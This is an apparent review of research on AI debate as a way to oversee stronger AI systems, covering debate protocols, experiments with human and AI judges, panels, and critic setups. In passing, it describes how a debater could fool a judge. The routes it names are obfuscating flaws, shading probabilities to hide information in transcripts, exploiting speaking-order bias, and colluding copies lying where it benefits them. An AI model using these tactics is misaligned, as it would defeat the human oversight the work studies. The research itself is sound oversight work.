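If Bob never stops the debate, Alice's final answer stands. Neither debater alone controls the random number, so Alice can't choose random outcomes that suit her. This closes the gap in the 2018 halving argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of research on caffeine and learning. Alice leaves out one study and says that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

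The protocol accepts a true claim at least three fifths of the time and a false one at most two fifths of the time. Repeating the debate and taking the majority makes it as reliable as the organisers like. The guarantee depends on a number K, which measures how sensitive the conclusion is to small changes in people's judgements:

change in the probability of the final answer < K × largest change in the probability of any one judgement

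If K is small, slight errors in Alice's probabilities can't add up to a wrong conclusion. The number of human judgements grows with the square of K, so the protocol saves work only if K is well below the square root of T.

The constant can also be large. When K is 1, the published formula requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. The formula was designed for the proof, and a practical version could presumably use far fewer. Other limits would be harder to remove. Debaters must predict human judgements very accurately, and they must write out the whole argument in steps that people could check. The paper leaves open what happens if the judge is wrong about some questions.

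### Making the objector give odds

Writing everything out for a large software project would mean explaining how and why every piece of the code works. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) try to keep the efficiency of halving while protecting Bob from obfuscation. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, only states how likely each is to be true, and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high, too low or about right. She breaks that sub-claim down, and the process repeats until a person judges the last one.

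Suppose Alice makes ten sub-claims and both debaters know that exactly one is false, but neither knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice now has to find an estimate that is badly wrong, and she can't, because she doesn't know where the flaw is either. She therefore gains almost nothing, whereas in the older game Bob would probably have lost.

Bob could try to cheat by calling everything unlikely, so the scoring punishes inconsistency. Alice's reward in each round is

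ρ^(−k) × a × (m − p)

Here p is Bob's earlier estimate for the claim under discussion, and a is 1 if Alice called the estimate too low, −1 if she called it too high and 0 if she accepted it. The organisers randomly draw answers to the new sub-claims using Bob's new probabilities, and m is 1 if those answers make the claim true and 0 if they don't. The number k counts down to 0 in the last round, where a human judgement replaces m. Because ρ is normally greater than 1, later rounds count for more. Bob's reward is the negative of Alice's.

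Suppose Bob gives a drug a 20% chance of working. Alice says this is too low, and proposes to settle the question by checking whether at least two of three studies are sound and favourable. If Bob gives each study an independent 90% chance of being both, he is committed to a 97% chance that at least two are, and Alice scores about 0.77 on average before scaling. If he gives the studies low chances to stay consistent with his 20%, Alice can challenge one of those estimates, and a person will eventually look at that study.

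A way of breaking down a claim meets the stability condition, and is called ρ-stable, if, whenever each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. If a claim depends on a majority of studies and two thirds support it, ρ is 4. If a claim requires all q sub-claims to be true, ρ is q.

The paper proves a guarantee for each side. If Alice is honest, knows the answers to her sub-claims and has a stable way of breaking them down, she can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) in a debate with d levels, whatever Bob does. If Alice is dishonest, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward close to what she deserves for her rate of correct answers, even if her argument is unstable or obfuscated. This strategy takes only moderately more computation than Alice's own. However, the bound on Bob's computation contains a factor of 2^(3q), where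 q is the number of sub-claims per level. With ten sub-claims this factor is about a billion, so q has to stay small.

The protocol rejects a true claim if the only way to break it down is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, but it could rule out many mathematical proofs, where one bad step ruins the result. They suggest using a proof checker such as Lean for those and keeping debate for arguments from many pieces of uncertain evidence.

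The first version of this paper, from 2025, had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability using the wrong kind of probability. Three researchers who have since become co-authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version contains the correction.

### How much checking is enough

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge has to read to decide a debate correctly. For yes-or-no questions about an input of n bits, it shows that a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to log n can decide exactly the questions in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with one fixed hint allowed for each input length. These are also the questions that debate can settle efficiently, so limiting the judge to this little reading does not, in principle, rule any of them out.

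A computation can be represented as a circuit of s simple logic gates. Alice again writes everything out, in this case the output of each gate, and Bob gives the address of one that he says is wrong. The judge reads the address, which takes log₂ s bits, and three more bits for the gate's output and its two inputs. For a circuit of about a million gates, this comes to 23 bits. No method could do much better in general, since any judge needs at least log₂ n bits if the answer depends on all n bits of the input.

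The paper assumes all-powerful debaters, so it doesn't deal with obfuscation. It also counts bits, which are a poor measure of human effort. Reading 23 bits takes only a moment, but deciding whether a study has a clear flaw may take an afternoon.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same stable problems that prover-estimator debate handles. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob then either wins the debate by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, or picks a sub-claim to pursue.

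Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the published papers on a question support her, and that a majority would be enough. If she is wrong about the majority, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because if he picks at random from the two thirds she counts as support, he has at least a one in four chance of picking one she misdescribed. If Alice had said that 50 papers out of 99 support her, Bob would have won by pointing out that one misdescribed paper could change the result.

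The one-in-four chance is 1/ρ, and Li and colleagues show how to calculate the best odds for Bob's random choice when evidence is combined in other ways. With d levels, his chance of catching a false claim is at least 1/ρ^d per debate. If ρ is 4 and there are five levels with 99 papers or sub-claims at each, reading everything would mean looking at about 9.5 billion items, while about 3,100 repeated debates would catch a false claim 95% of the time. The method saves nothing for the 1,024 payments, because each total depends on both halves, so ρ is 2 and ten levels give 2^10 = 1,024.

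Under this protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does. This is a stronger guarantee than that of prover-estimator debate, which holds on average over many questions and in which Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's. But the protocol may be more vulnerable to the judge's mistakes. If one caught lie is enough to reject a claim, a judge who mistakes one true item in a thousand for a lie would probably reject an honest Alice at some point in 3,100 debates.

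Li and colleagues also prove that a protocol needs at least ρ^d queries, up to a constant factor, if it treats human judgement as a black box, using people's judgements but no information about how they make them. A protocol that needs fewer queries, or that works for less stable arguments, would therefore have to use some information about how human judgements relate to one another. No theoretical work on debate has done this so far.

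### What else the judge learns

All these guarantees cover only the verdict. A debater usually has several ways to win, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that it can choose among them for its own reasons. If a passport problem and an airline strike each rule out a trip to Bali, Alice can win truthfully by citing either. If she always cites the strike, the judge may form an opinion of the airline that nobody debated.

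Holland and colleagues study a version of this in the 2023 protocol, where Alice's probabilities only have to be nearly right. When the true figure is 75%, she could report 75.05% or 74.95% with little risk of losing. By shading her figures up or down, she can put information about some unrelated matter into the transcript. The amount per step is tiny, growing with the square of the shading, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of steps. They measure the information in the transcript, whether or not the judge notices it. As a partial remedy, Bob also looks for errors in the same direction over a series of steps. This limits shading but gives the judge more work, and it doesn't stop Alice from sending information in other ways.

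Debate also can't, in general, check a conclusion while keeping the data behind it confidential, as Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*. For example, an employer may want to know whether an AI system was right to call someone fit to work at heights, without seeing that person's medical records. If both debaters have the records, a dishonest one can reveal them. If only the honest one has them, the judge or the opponent can still recover them in some cases. The paper proposes instead that whoever supplies the judgements, such as a doctor, digitally sign each answer. A single AI system could then prove its conclusion without facing an opponent or revealing the records, but everyone would have to trust the person who signs.

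### What experiments would have to show

The theory gives reasons to expect that debate could favour the truth under certain conditions. Whether real models and real judges meet them is a matter for experiments, which would have to bear out the following assumptions:

- An honest debater can find the flaw in a false argument that its opponent has built to hide it, or can at least give sensible odds on where it lies.
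- At least one debater is really trying to expose the other. Two copies of a model may have the same blind spot, and they may learn to cooperate against the judge if the game stops being zero-sum.
- The judge is right about the last step, including on the questions that debaters choose because they expect a mistake.
- Debaters can explain what they know in steps that a person can check. These must be few enough to write out in full, or the argument must survive a few errors.
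- Debaters can predict human judgements accurately enough for the protocols that rely on stated probabilities.
- Training settles on honest play. Irving and colleagues worried about a cycle in which both agents become honest, forget how to expose lies, and then lose to an agent that starts lying again.
- The judge's opinion settles before the debate ends. If each new statement reverses it, the winner is whoever happens to speak last.
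- Judges who reach the right verdict don't come away misled about something else.

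## Does hearing both sides help a judge who knows less than the debaters?

Hearing both sides usually helps when the debaters can show the judge facts the judge lacks. Most of the early successes came from experiments in which debaters could quote a text the judge couldn't read. When the judge has the same facts but is less able, the results are mixed, and some AI judges do worse after a debate than before it.

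### Stories the judge could not read

The early experiments mostly used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, many of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, paid 14 experienced writers to argue for a right or a wrong answer in at most 500 characters, backed by up to three short quotations. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. All of them could open the story, some also saw the quotations, and others saw both the quotations and the arguments. Judges did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the quotations, and adding the arguments did not help them.

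*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of rebuttals, because the writers in the same group's earlier study hadn't answered one another. The researchers also kept only the better half of their judges and allowed five minutes per judgment. Judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time when they had the story and quotations, and 72.2% when they also read the arguments and rebuttals. The difference was small enough to be due to chance.

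One of their questions suggests why a rebuttal may not help. It was about an alien ship's main concern. The right answer was delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer was delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted a line in which the ship worries that its masters want the passengers undamaged, and argued that bounty hunters would want the same. The best reply is that the story never mentions bounty hunters, but no quotation can prove that. Similarly, the honest debater in the 2018 digit experiment couldn't show an empty spot in the image.

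In later experiments, judges could see only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. Julian Michael and colleagues tested this with human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer. Khan, Hughes and colleagues used language models as the debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Their software marked each quotation that matched the story word for word, so judges could tell if a debater had invented one. Human judges were right 88% of the time and AI judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% when they answered without hearing any arguments. Selecting for more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate.

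Those low starting figures show that the judges were close to guessing between two answers, so almost any genuine passage from the story would have helped them. The crowdworkers in the 2022 experiment improved with quotations alone, and quotations probably account for some of the gain in the hidden-story experiments too. A matched quotation also gives a weak judge something easy to check, as the single payment did at the end of the dispute over the company's total.

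### The same facts, less ability

A supervisor of a very capable AI system may be able to read every line of a program and still not understand it. Hiding a story from the judge doesn't imitate that situation well, so Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared tasks with a hidden text to mathematics, coding and logic tasks where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges ranged from the same model down to the much smaller Gemma 7B.

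When the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, the judge was more accurate with debate than when answering alone. When there was no hidden text, the results depended on the task and the judge. Debate could lower accuracy, both when the judge was much weaker than the debaters and when it was the same model as them. Stronger debaters made judges more accurate, though by less than Khan and colleagues had found.

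Kenton and colleagues suggested that AI judges may do poorly partly because developers train language models to answer questions directly. The models may have had little training in weighing two opposing arguments and picking a winner. If so, a poor result from a judge that wasn't trained for debate doesn't show that the arguments were uninformative.

### People who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) chose a subject on which people had strong views. They collected 121 claims about COVID-19 with known answers, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical ones. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about the pandemic and 34 sceptics as judges. Two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, argued over each claim for three rounds, and the judge could question them.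 In the consultancy sessions, one copy argued for a side that the experimenters picked at random. The AI systems could cite reference sources, so in this experiment too they had information that the judges lacked.

| Judges | Right before → after debate | Right before → after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

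Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics somewhat more accurate. This is why mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy, while sceptics were only 4.7 points more accurate, and the sceptics' difference could be due to chance.

Consultancy also left people badly overconfident. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome. A perfect score is 0, and a judge who always said 50% would score 0.25. Debate improved the judges' score from 0.272 to 0.231. Consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335, so those judges would have scored better by always saying 50%.

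### A consultant who is wrong half the time

All of these comparisons use a consultant that must defend a false answer in about half the sessions. In the figures from Rahman and colleagues, judges were right about 84% of the time after the consultant argued for the right answer, but only about 37% of the time after it argued for the wrong one. The 60% in the table is the average of the two, so it depends heavily on how often the consultant must defend a false answer.

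Now suppose a consultant is right with probability q and judges trust it exactly as much as they trusted this one. Their accuracy would be roughly

37% + q × 47%

At q = 0.7 this equals the 70% that judges reached after a debate, and at q = 0.9 it is 79%. So a single adviser that is usually right and free to choose which answer to defend could help a judge more than a debate in which half of what the judge reads defends a wrong answer. People would probably trust such an adviser more after seeing its record, which would help them when it was right but mislead them when it was wrong.

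But there is a good reason for the rule. Debate is supposed to work even if the AI system is trying to deceive its supervisor, and a supervisor who can't check the answers doesn't know q. An adviser that is right 90% of the time on harmless questions may be wrong on exactly the questions where it would benefit from lying.

Other comparisons avoid making a lone consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. When Kenton and colleagues let the AI systems choose which answer to defend, judges accepted wrong answers less often after debate than after consultancy. Elasky and colleagues leave a critic free to agree. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) uses "double consultancy", in which the judge hears two opposed consultants who don't respond to each other. Judges were still more accurate with trained debaters,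 even in a one-turn version where the debaters couldn't respond to each other. This suggests that training against an opponent had made the debaters' arguments more useful.

### Nineteen corrected, four misled

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, gave the debaters no reference sources and no hidden text. They picked ten scientific and technological developments that many people know little about, including quantum computers, printed human organs, and supersonic aircraft. For each development, they wrote ten pairs of specific statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false one is that the government funded exploratory research and gave up because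 supersonic flight wasn't viable.

Participants first said whether they thought people had developed supersonic aircraft at all. About half had the right general belief on their topic. They then chose between the two specific statements, read a three-round debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each person judged only one debate. The October 2026 paper reports percentages, which correspond to these numbers of people:

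| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 92 | 80 |
| Right before | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Right after | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Wrong answers corrected | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Right answers abandoned | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |

The debate group's accuracy rose by a statistically significant amount, while consultancy produced no gain. But the debate group started ten points lower, so it had more mistakes to correct. Its starting accuracy was below the 50% expected from guessing, because the false statements were plausible and judges with a mistaken general belief chose the true statement only 20% of the time. The groups' final accuracy differed by nine points, which could easily be chance with so few people.

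The last two rows show that consultancy corrected 41% of the wrong answers and debate 35%, so debate was no better at correcting mistakes. But people gave up far more of their right answers after consultancy (44%) than after debate (11%). Rahman and colleagues found the same pattern. Their mainstream judges switched from right to wrong in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates, while the rates at which people corrected mistakes did not differ reliably between the two methods. In both studies, an opponent mainly stopped a persuasive system from talking people out of right answers.

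That is useful, but it is less than the paper's title suggests. Most people who started with a wrong answer kept it. Judges with a mistaken general belief improved from 20.0% to 44.4% accuracy, which is still below the 50% expected from random guessing. No group read a neutral article instead of a debate, so the experiment can't show whether people needed an argument or just facts about supersonic aircraft.

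As in the COVID-19 study, consultancy raised people's confidence without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with 58 to 68 in the debate group. In a larger pool of people who had read debates, highly confident people were right more often. Individuals were right 61.3% of the time overall, and 75% of the time when they reported a confidence of at least 85. A supervisor could use confidence to decide which verdicts to accept, although only 27.6% of judgments were that confident.

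Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate changes people's beliefs beyond the statement being debated. Another 89 people read a debate on one statement and then answered a different question on the same topic. After the debate on American policy, for example, they were asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 58.4% on the new question, compared with 50.6% on the original. This is consistent with a change in people's general beliefs, but also with no effect.

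### AI judges and the order of the arguments

AI judges are cheaper than people, and any system that trains on millions of debates would need them. Carro and colleagues had eight models judge the same debates.

| AI judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
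| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma are statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4 also did worse after consultancy, falling from 84.4% to 76.6%.

The three small models at the bottom of the table lost accuracy largely because of the order in which they read the arguments. The experimenters showed every debate twice, once with each side first. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the true side came first, well above its starting accuracy, and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. A supervisor can detect this error by running each debate in both orders and treating a changed verdict as no verdict. A debater that noticed the bias could exploit it if the protocol let it choose when to speak, which would be a simple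 case of judge hacking.

The effect of speaking order on the same model can vary between experiments, so testing for this bias once isn't enough. In the COVID-19 study, speaking order affected Qwen2.5-7B less than GPT-4o. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, it strongly affected the same Qwen model. When the model started with the right general belief, it chose correctly 86.2% of the time if the true side came first and 58.3% if it came second.

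### Telling a model what to believe

Most of these models already knew most of the answers, so there were few mistakes to correct. To imitate the human experiment, Carro and colleagues told each judge to hold either the true or the false general belief about the topic. Before a debate, judges with the true belief were nearly always right and judges with the false one were nearly always wrong, so average accuracy was close to 50%.

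Debate mostly reinforced the belief Claude Sonnet 4 had been instructed to hold. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when that belief was true and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false. Consultancy, in which the model heard only one advocate, had the opposite effect. Accuracy fell from 92% to 75% with the true belief and rose from 11% to 21% with the false one. An unopposed advocate seems to have swayed the model towards whichever side the advocate argued. In debate, the model read both sides and so had arguments for whichever belief it started with.

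Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o were easier to correct. Gemini's accuracy rose from 50.3% to 60.1% overall, and from 3.5% to 20.2% when it was assigned a false belief. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 53.8% to 60.9%. GPT-5.2, the only model that had clearly improved without an assigned belief, barely changed overall, and its accuracy when assigned a false belief fell from 16.7% to 5.6%.

These figures may not measure changes of belief. The instructions asked the model to answer from an assigned point of view, but to revise that view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. When a model kept its false answer, the arguments for the true side may have failed to change its belief, or the model may have been following the instruction to answer from its assigned view. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this problem. With the small models, they also tried clamping some internal signals to make the model behave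 more like a character who would hold the chosen belief. Debate didn't reliably improve any small model under any of these methods.

### Two studies that disagree about AI judges

Rahman and colleagues were much more optimistic about AI judges. They built personas from their human participants, each with the person's age, education, politics and answers to questions about COVID-19, and had GPT-4o judge debates in character. These judges were more accurate than the people they imitated. The two studies share two judge models, so we can compare them directly.

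| | Rahman and colleagues | Carro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | COVID-19 | Ten scientific and technological developments |
| Debaters | GPT-4o with reference sources | Claude Opus 4.5 without sources |
| Source of the judge's assigned belief | Profile of a real participant | Instruction to hold a true or false general belief |
| People after debate | 70.1% | 57.6% |
| GPT-4o after debate, no assigned belief | 69.8% | 84.9% |
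| GPT-4o after debate, assigned belief | 77.3% to 78.5% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after debate, no assigned belief | 70.7% | 58.6% |

The studies disagree partly because they compared debate with different things. Rahman and colleagues mainly compared it with consultancy, and debate did better for every type of judge, by 19 points for Qwen. Carro and colleagues mainly compared each judge with its own earlier answer. The COVID-19 study reports only that debate sometimes made Qwen more accurate than it was alone, so it doesn't show that debate generally improved on an AI judge's unaided answer. But the studies also disagree about consultancy, since debate did not beat it in Carro and colleagues' study when Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge.

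Prior knowledge explains some of the rest. GPT-4o answered 86.4% of the technology questions correctly before reading anything, so a debate could add little. But prior knowledge can't explain why several models got worse, because a model that can already answer correctly should more easily identify the false side.

The way the experimenters assigned beliefs probably matters more. A participant who doubts vaccines may still know something about cloth masks, so the profiles did not determine the judge's view of most individual claims. The false beliefs in the technology study almost directly implied the false statement. A judge that must believe nobody has built a supersonic aircraft can hardly accept that the United States restricted a market for them. This would explain why GPT-4o did so much worse with an assigned belief in the technology study than in the other, but not why a profile raised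 its accuracy by eight points. The published consultancy instructions for judges with profiles contain extra rules about what counts as verified evidence. If the debate instructions included the same rules, they may account for part of the increase.

The topic seems to matter less. Rahman and colleagues also tested AI judges on climate claims and found much the same pattern as for COVID-19. Consultants who argued for the right answer helped the judges, those who argued for the wrong one made their judgments much worse, and judges were steadier after debates.

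A larger gap in ability between debater and judge doesn't explain the better results either. With profiles, GPT-4o was the most accurate judge in the COVID-19 study, even though it was judging debates between copies of itself and so there was no gap. But those debaters had reference sources, which fits the earlier pattern that debate works best when it brings the judge new evidence. Carro and colleagues give a similar explanation for why their AI judges gained less than those of Khan and colleagues. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by repeating the technology debates with the same judges and letting the debaters cite sources.

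### How success falls as the gap grows

Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the gap in ability between judge and debaters is neither very small nor very large. GPT-5.2 benefited from debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters in ability, and the small models may have been too weak to assess the arguments. This account doesn't fit human judges well, because they benefited even though their gap was presumably the largest. People and small language models evidently differ in more than overall ability, and one difference may be how easily the order of the arguments sways them.

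Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, studied the gap more systematically. They treated oversight as a contest between an overseer and a stronger system and gave each an Elo rating, the kind of score that ranks chess players. The overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((S − O)/400))

where O is the overseer's rating at that particular contest and S is the stronger system's. Each rating rises in a straight line with a model's general ability, between a floor where the model can't do the task and a ceiling where further ability makes no difference. What matters is how steeply the ratings rise. Suppose that neither side has a built-in advantage. If a point of general ability is worth one point in the contest, an overseer that is 400 points behind wins one time in eleven. If it is worth half a point, the overseer wins 24% of the time.

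They also considered a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so adding steps does not always help. Suppose the overseer's role carries an advantage of 400 points, exactly enough to cancel the gap between the trusted model and the strongest one. Overseeing the strongest model directly then succeeds half the time. With one model in between, each of the two steps has a 76% chance of success, and the chance that both succeed is 58%. With three models in between, there are four steps, and the chance that all succeed falls to 52%.

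For a gap of 400 points in general ability, Engels and colleagues estimated that such oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a party game about spotting liars), 10.0% in finding flaws planted in code, and 9.4% in a war game. All four rates fell further as the overseen systems became stronger. The debate figure is hard to compare with the others because a judge guessing between two answers would be right half the time, while guessing would find a hidden flaw in a program less often. In absolute terms, 51.7% is poor protection. The estimates extrapolate from models available in early 2025, and the trends could differ for newer ones.

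### Several judges instead of one

If individual judges make different mistakes, a group might cancel them out. Carro and colleagues tested this first with people. They put participants who had read the same debate, but had never met, into groups of three and took each group's majority answer. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest of any method the researchers tried with people. Most of the improvement came from the debate, since individuals in an overlapping sample were right 61.3% of the time after reading one. A simple vote added perhaps one percentage point, and weighting by confidence added a few more.

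Discussing the debate did not measurably improve judges' accuracy. After reading the debate, groups of two to four people talked in a chat room for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. When one person deliberated with two AI models, the person's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance.

The AI panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs. Most judges held the true general belief in half the panels and the false one in the other half. This design puts overall accuracy near 50%, so only changes in accuracy are informative.

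| Panel of three copies of one model | Before debate | After debate | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | 53.8% |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 52.5% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| Discussion, agreement optional | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Discussion, agreement required | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |

Requiring panels to agree significantly lowered their accuracy, by five points overall. Nearly all of the harm occurred in panels where most judges held the correct belief. Their accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%, while panels with a mistaken majority hardly changed. When the panel had to agree, 53.8% of judges in the minority switched sides, compared with 25.1% when it didn't. However, the 4.1% of panels that never reached agreement were counted as wrong, so part of the five-point fall may reflect deadlock rather than shared mistakes.

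Weighting votes by confidence is riskier with AI judges than with people. In these panels, a judge's confidence rose by about ten points when its answer matched its assigned belief, but by only 3.5 points when its answer was correct. Judges with a false belief were therefore less confident when they were right than when they were wrong. Panels of seven copies of the model were not reliably more accurate than panels of three.

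Mixing models did change how discussions went. In panels of seven drawn from five different models, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% during the discussion, while in panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 it fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. In the single-model panels, judges in the minority were more likely to give up a right answer (16.5%) than to correct a wrong one (8.6%). In the mixed panels, they were more likely to correct a wrong answer (27.8%) than to give up a right one (11.1%).

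Carro and colleagues suggest that the pattern in single-model panels may challenge the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. That seems too strong, because the judges were acting out assigned beliefs and the difference between right and wrong minorities in those panels was not statistically significant.

The benefit of mixing has several possible causes. The mixed panels also had varied demographic profiles. They were about ten points more accurate before the discussion, apparently because some of the models resisted the false belief, so they had more right answers to share. The researchers didn't test a simple vote among mixed models, which might have produced the same six-point benefit without discussion.

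## When is a single objection worth having?

A single objection is worth having when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge makes sensible use of what the critic found. Elasky and colleagues reached roughly this conclusion in May 2026 by comparing judges who heard from a critic with judges who heard only from the agent defending its own answer. The critic helped with some pairs of models and made no difference with others, and nearly all the benefit came from its opening message.

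### Two hundred answers

Suppose a model answers 200 questions and gets 60 wrong. A critic objects to 48 of the wrong answers and 14 of the 140 right ones, so 77% of its objections are correct. The table compares four judges, using invented numbers.

| Judge | Wrong answers rejected (of 60) | Right answers rejected (of 140) | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 70% | 0.41 |
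| Ignores the critic and relies on its own reading | 24 | 10 | 77% | 0.68 |
| Obeys the critic | 48 | 14 | 87% | 0.85 |
| Checks each objection | 44 | 4 | 90% | 0.87 |

Accuracy is the share of all 200 verdicts that are correct. Macro-F1 is the name of the averaged score that Elasky and colleagues use. The half of it that covers wrong answers is

2R / (2R + F + M)

where R is the number of wrong answers the judge rejects, F is the number of right answers it rejects by mistake, and M is the number of wrong answers it accepts by mistake. For the judge that obeys the critic, this is 96 / (96 + 14 + 12), or 0.79. The score for right answers works the same way with accepting and rejecting swapped, and comes to 0.91, so macro-F1 is 0.85. The judge that accepts everything scores 0.82 on right answers but 0 on wrong ones, which is why its macro-F1 is so much lower than its accuracy.

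Checking objections is more accurate than obeying them here only because this judge checks well, upholding 44 of the 48 correct objections and dismissing 10 of the 14 false ones. A judge that dismissed every false objection but upheld only half of the correct ones would be 82% accurate, worse than the obedient judge.

The value of an objection also depends on how many answers are wrong. Suppose only 20 of the 200 are wrong and the critic is as good as before. It catches 16 wrong answers and attacks 18 right ones, so most of its objections are false. A judge that obeys every objection is 89% accurate, slightly below the 90% it would get by accepting every answer. Its macro-F1 is still higher, at 0.76 compared with 0.47. Which measure to trust depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Elasky and colleagues want to use verdicts as rewards in training. They argue that accepting a wrong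 answer is worse in that setting because it teaches a model that flawed reasoning is fine, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

### Five pairs of models, then eight

In the experiments, the same model plays both the proposer and the critic. The critic works through the proposer's solution and says whether it agrees. The proposer and critic then write two rounds of speeches before the weaker judge decides.

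The May paper covers five pairs of models on 976 programming-contest problems and the 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) added three pairs on mathematics problems. The table gives each judge's macro-F1. The numbers in the Qwen and gpt-oss names are model sizes in billions of parameters.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and opening critique | Full debate |
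|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
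| Maths | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Among the original five pairs, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in the top three rows and made no reliable difference in the next two. The gains in the top three came mainly from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. With the Gemini pair, for example, the judge accepted a wrong solution in 18.3% of consultancies and 8.3% of debates, and rarely rejected a right one in either.

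The mathematics results are weaker than the comparison with consultancy suggests. Debate beat consultancy for gpt-oss, but the judge did just as well when it saw only the answer. In consultancy, the proposer's defence of its own work had misled the judge, and in debate the critic only offset that effect. Full debate beat the answer-only judge by more than two points in four of the eight pairs.

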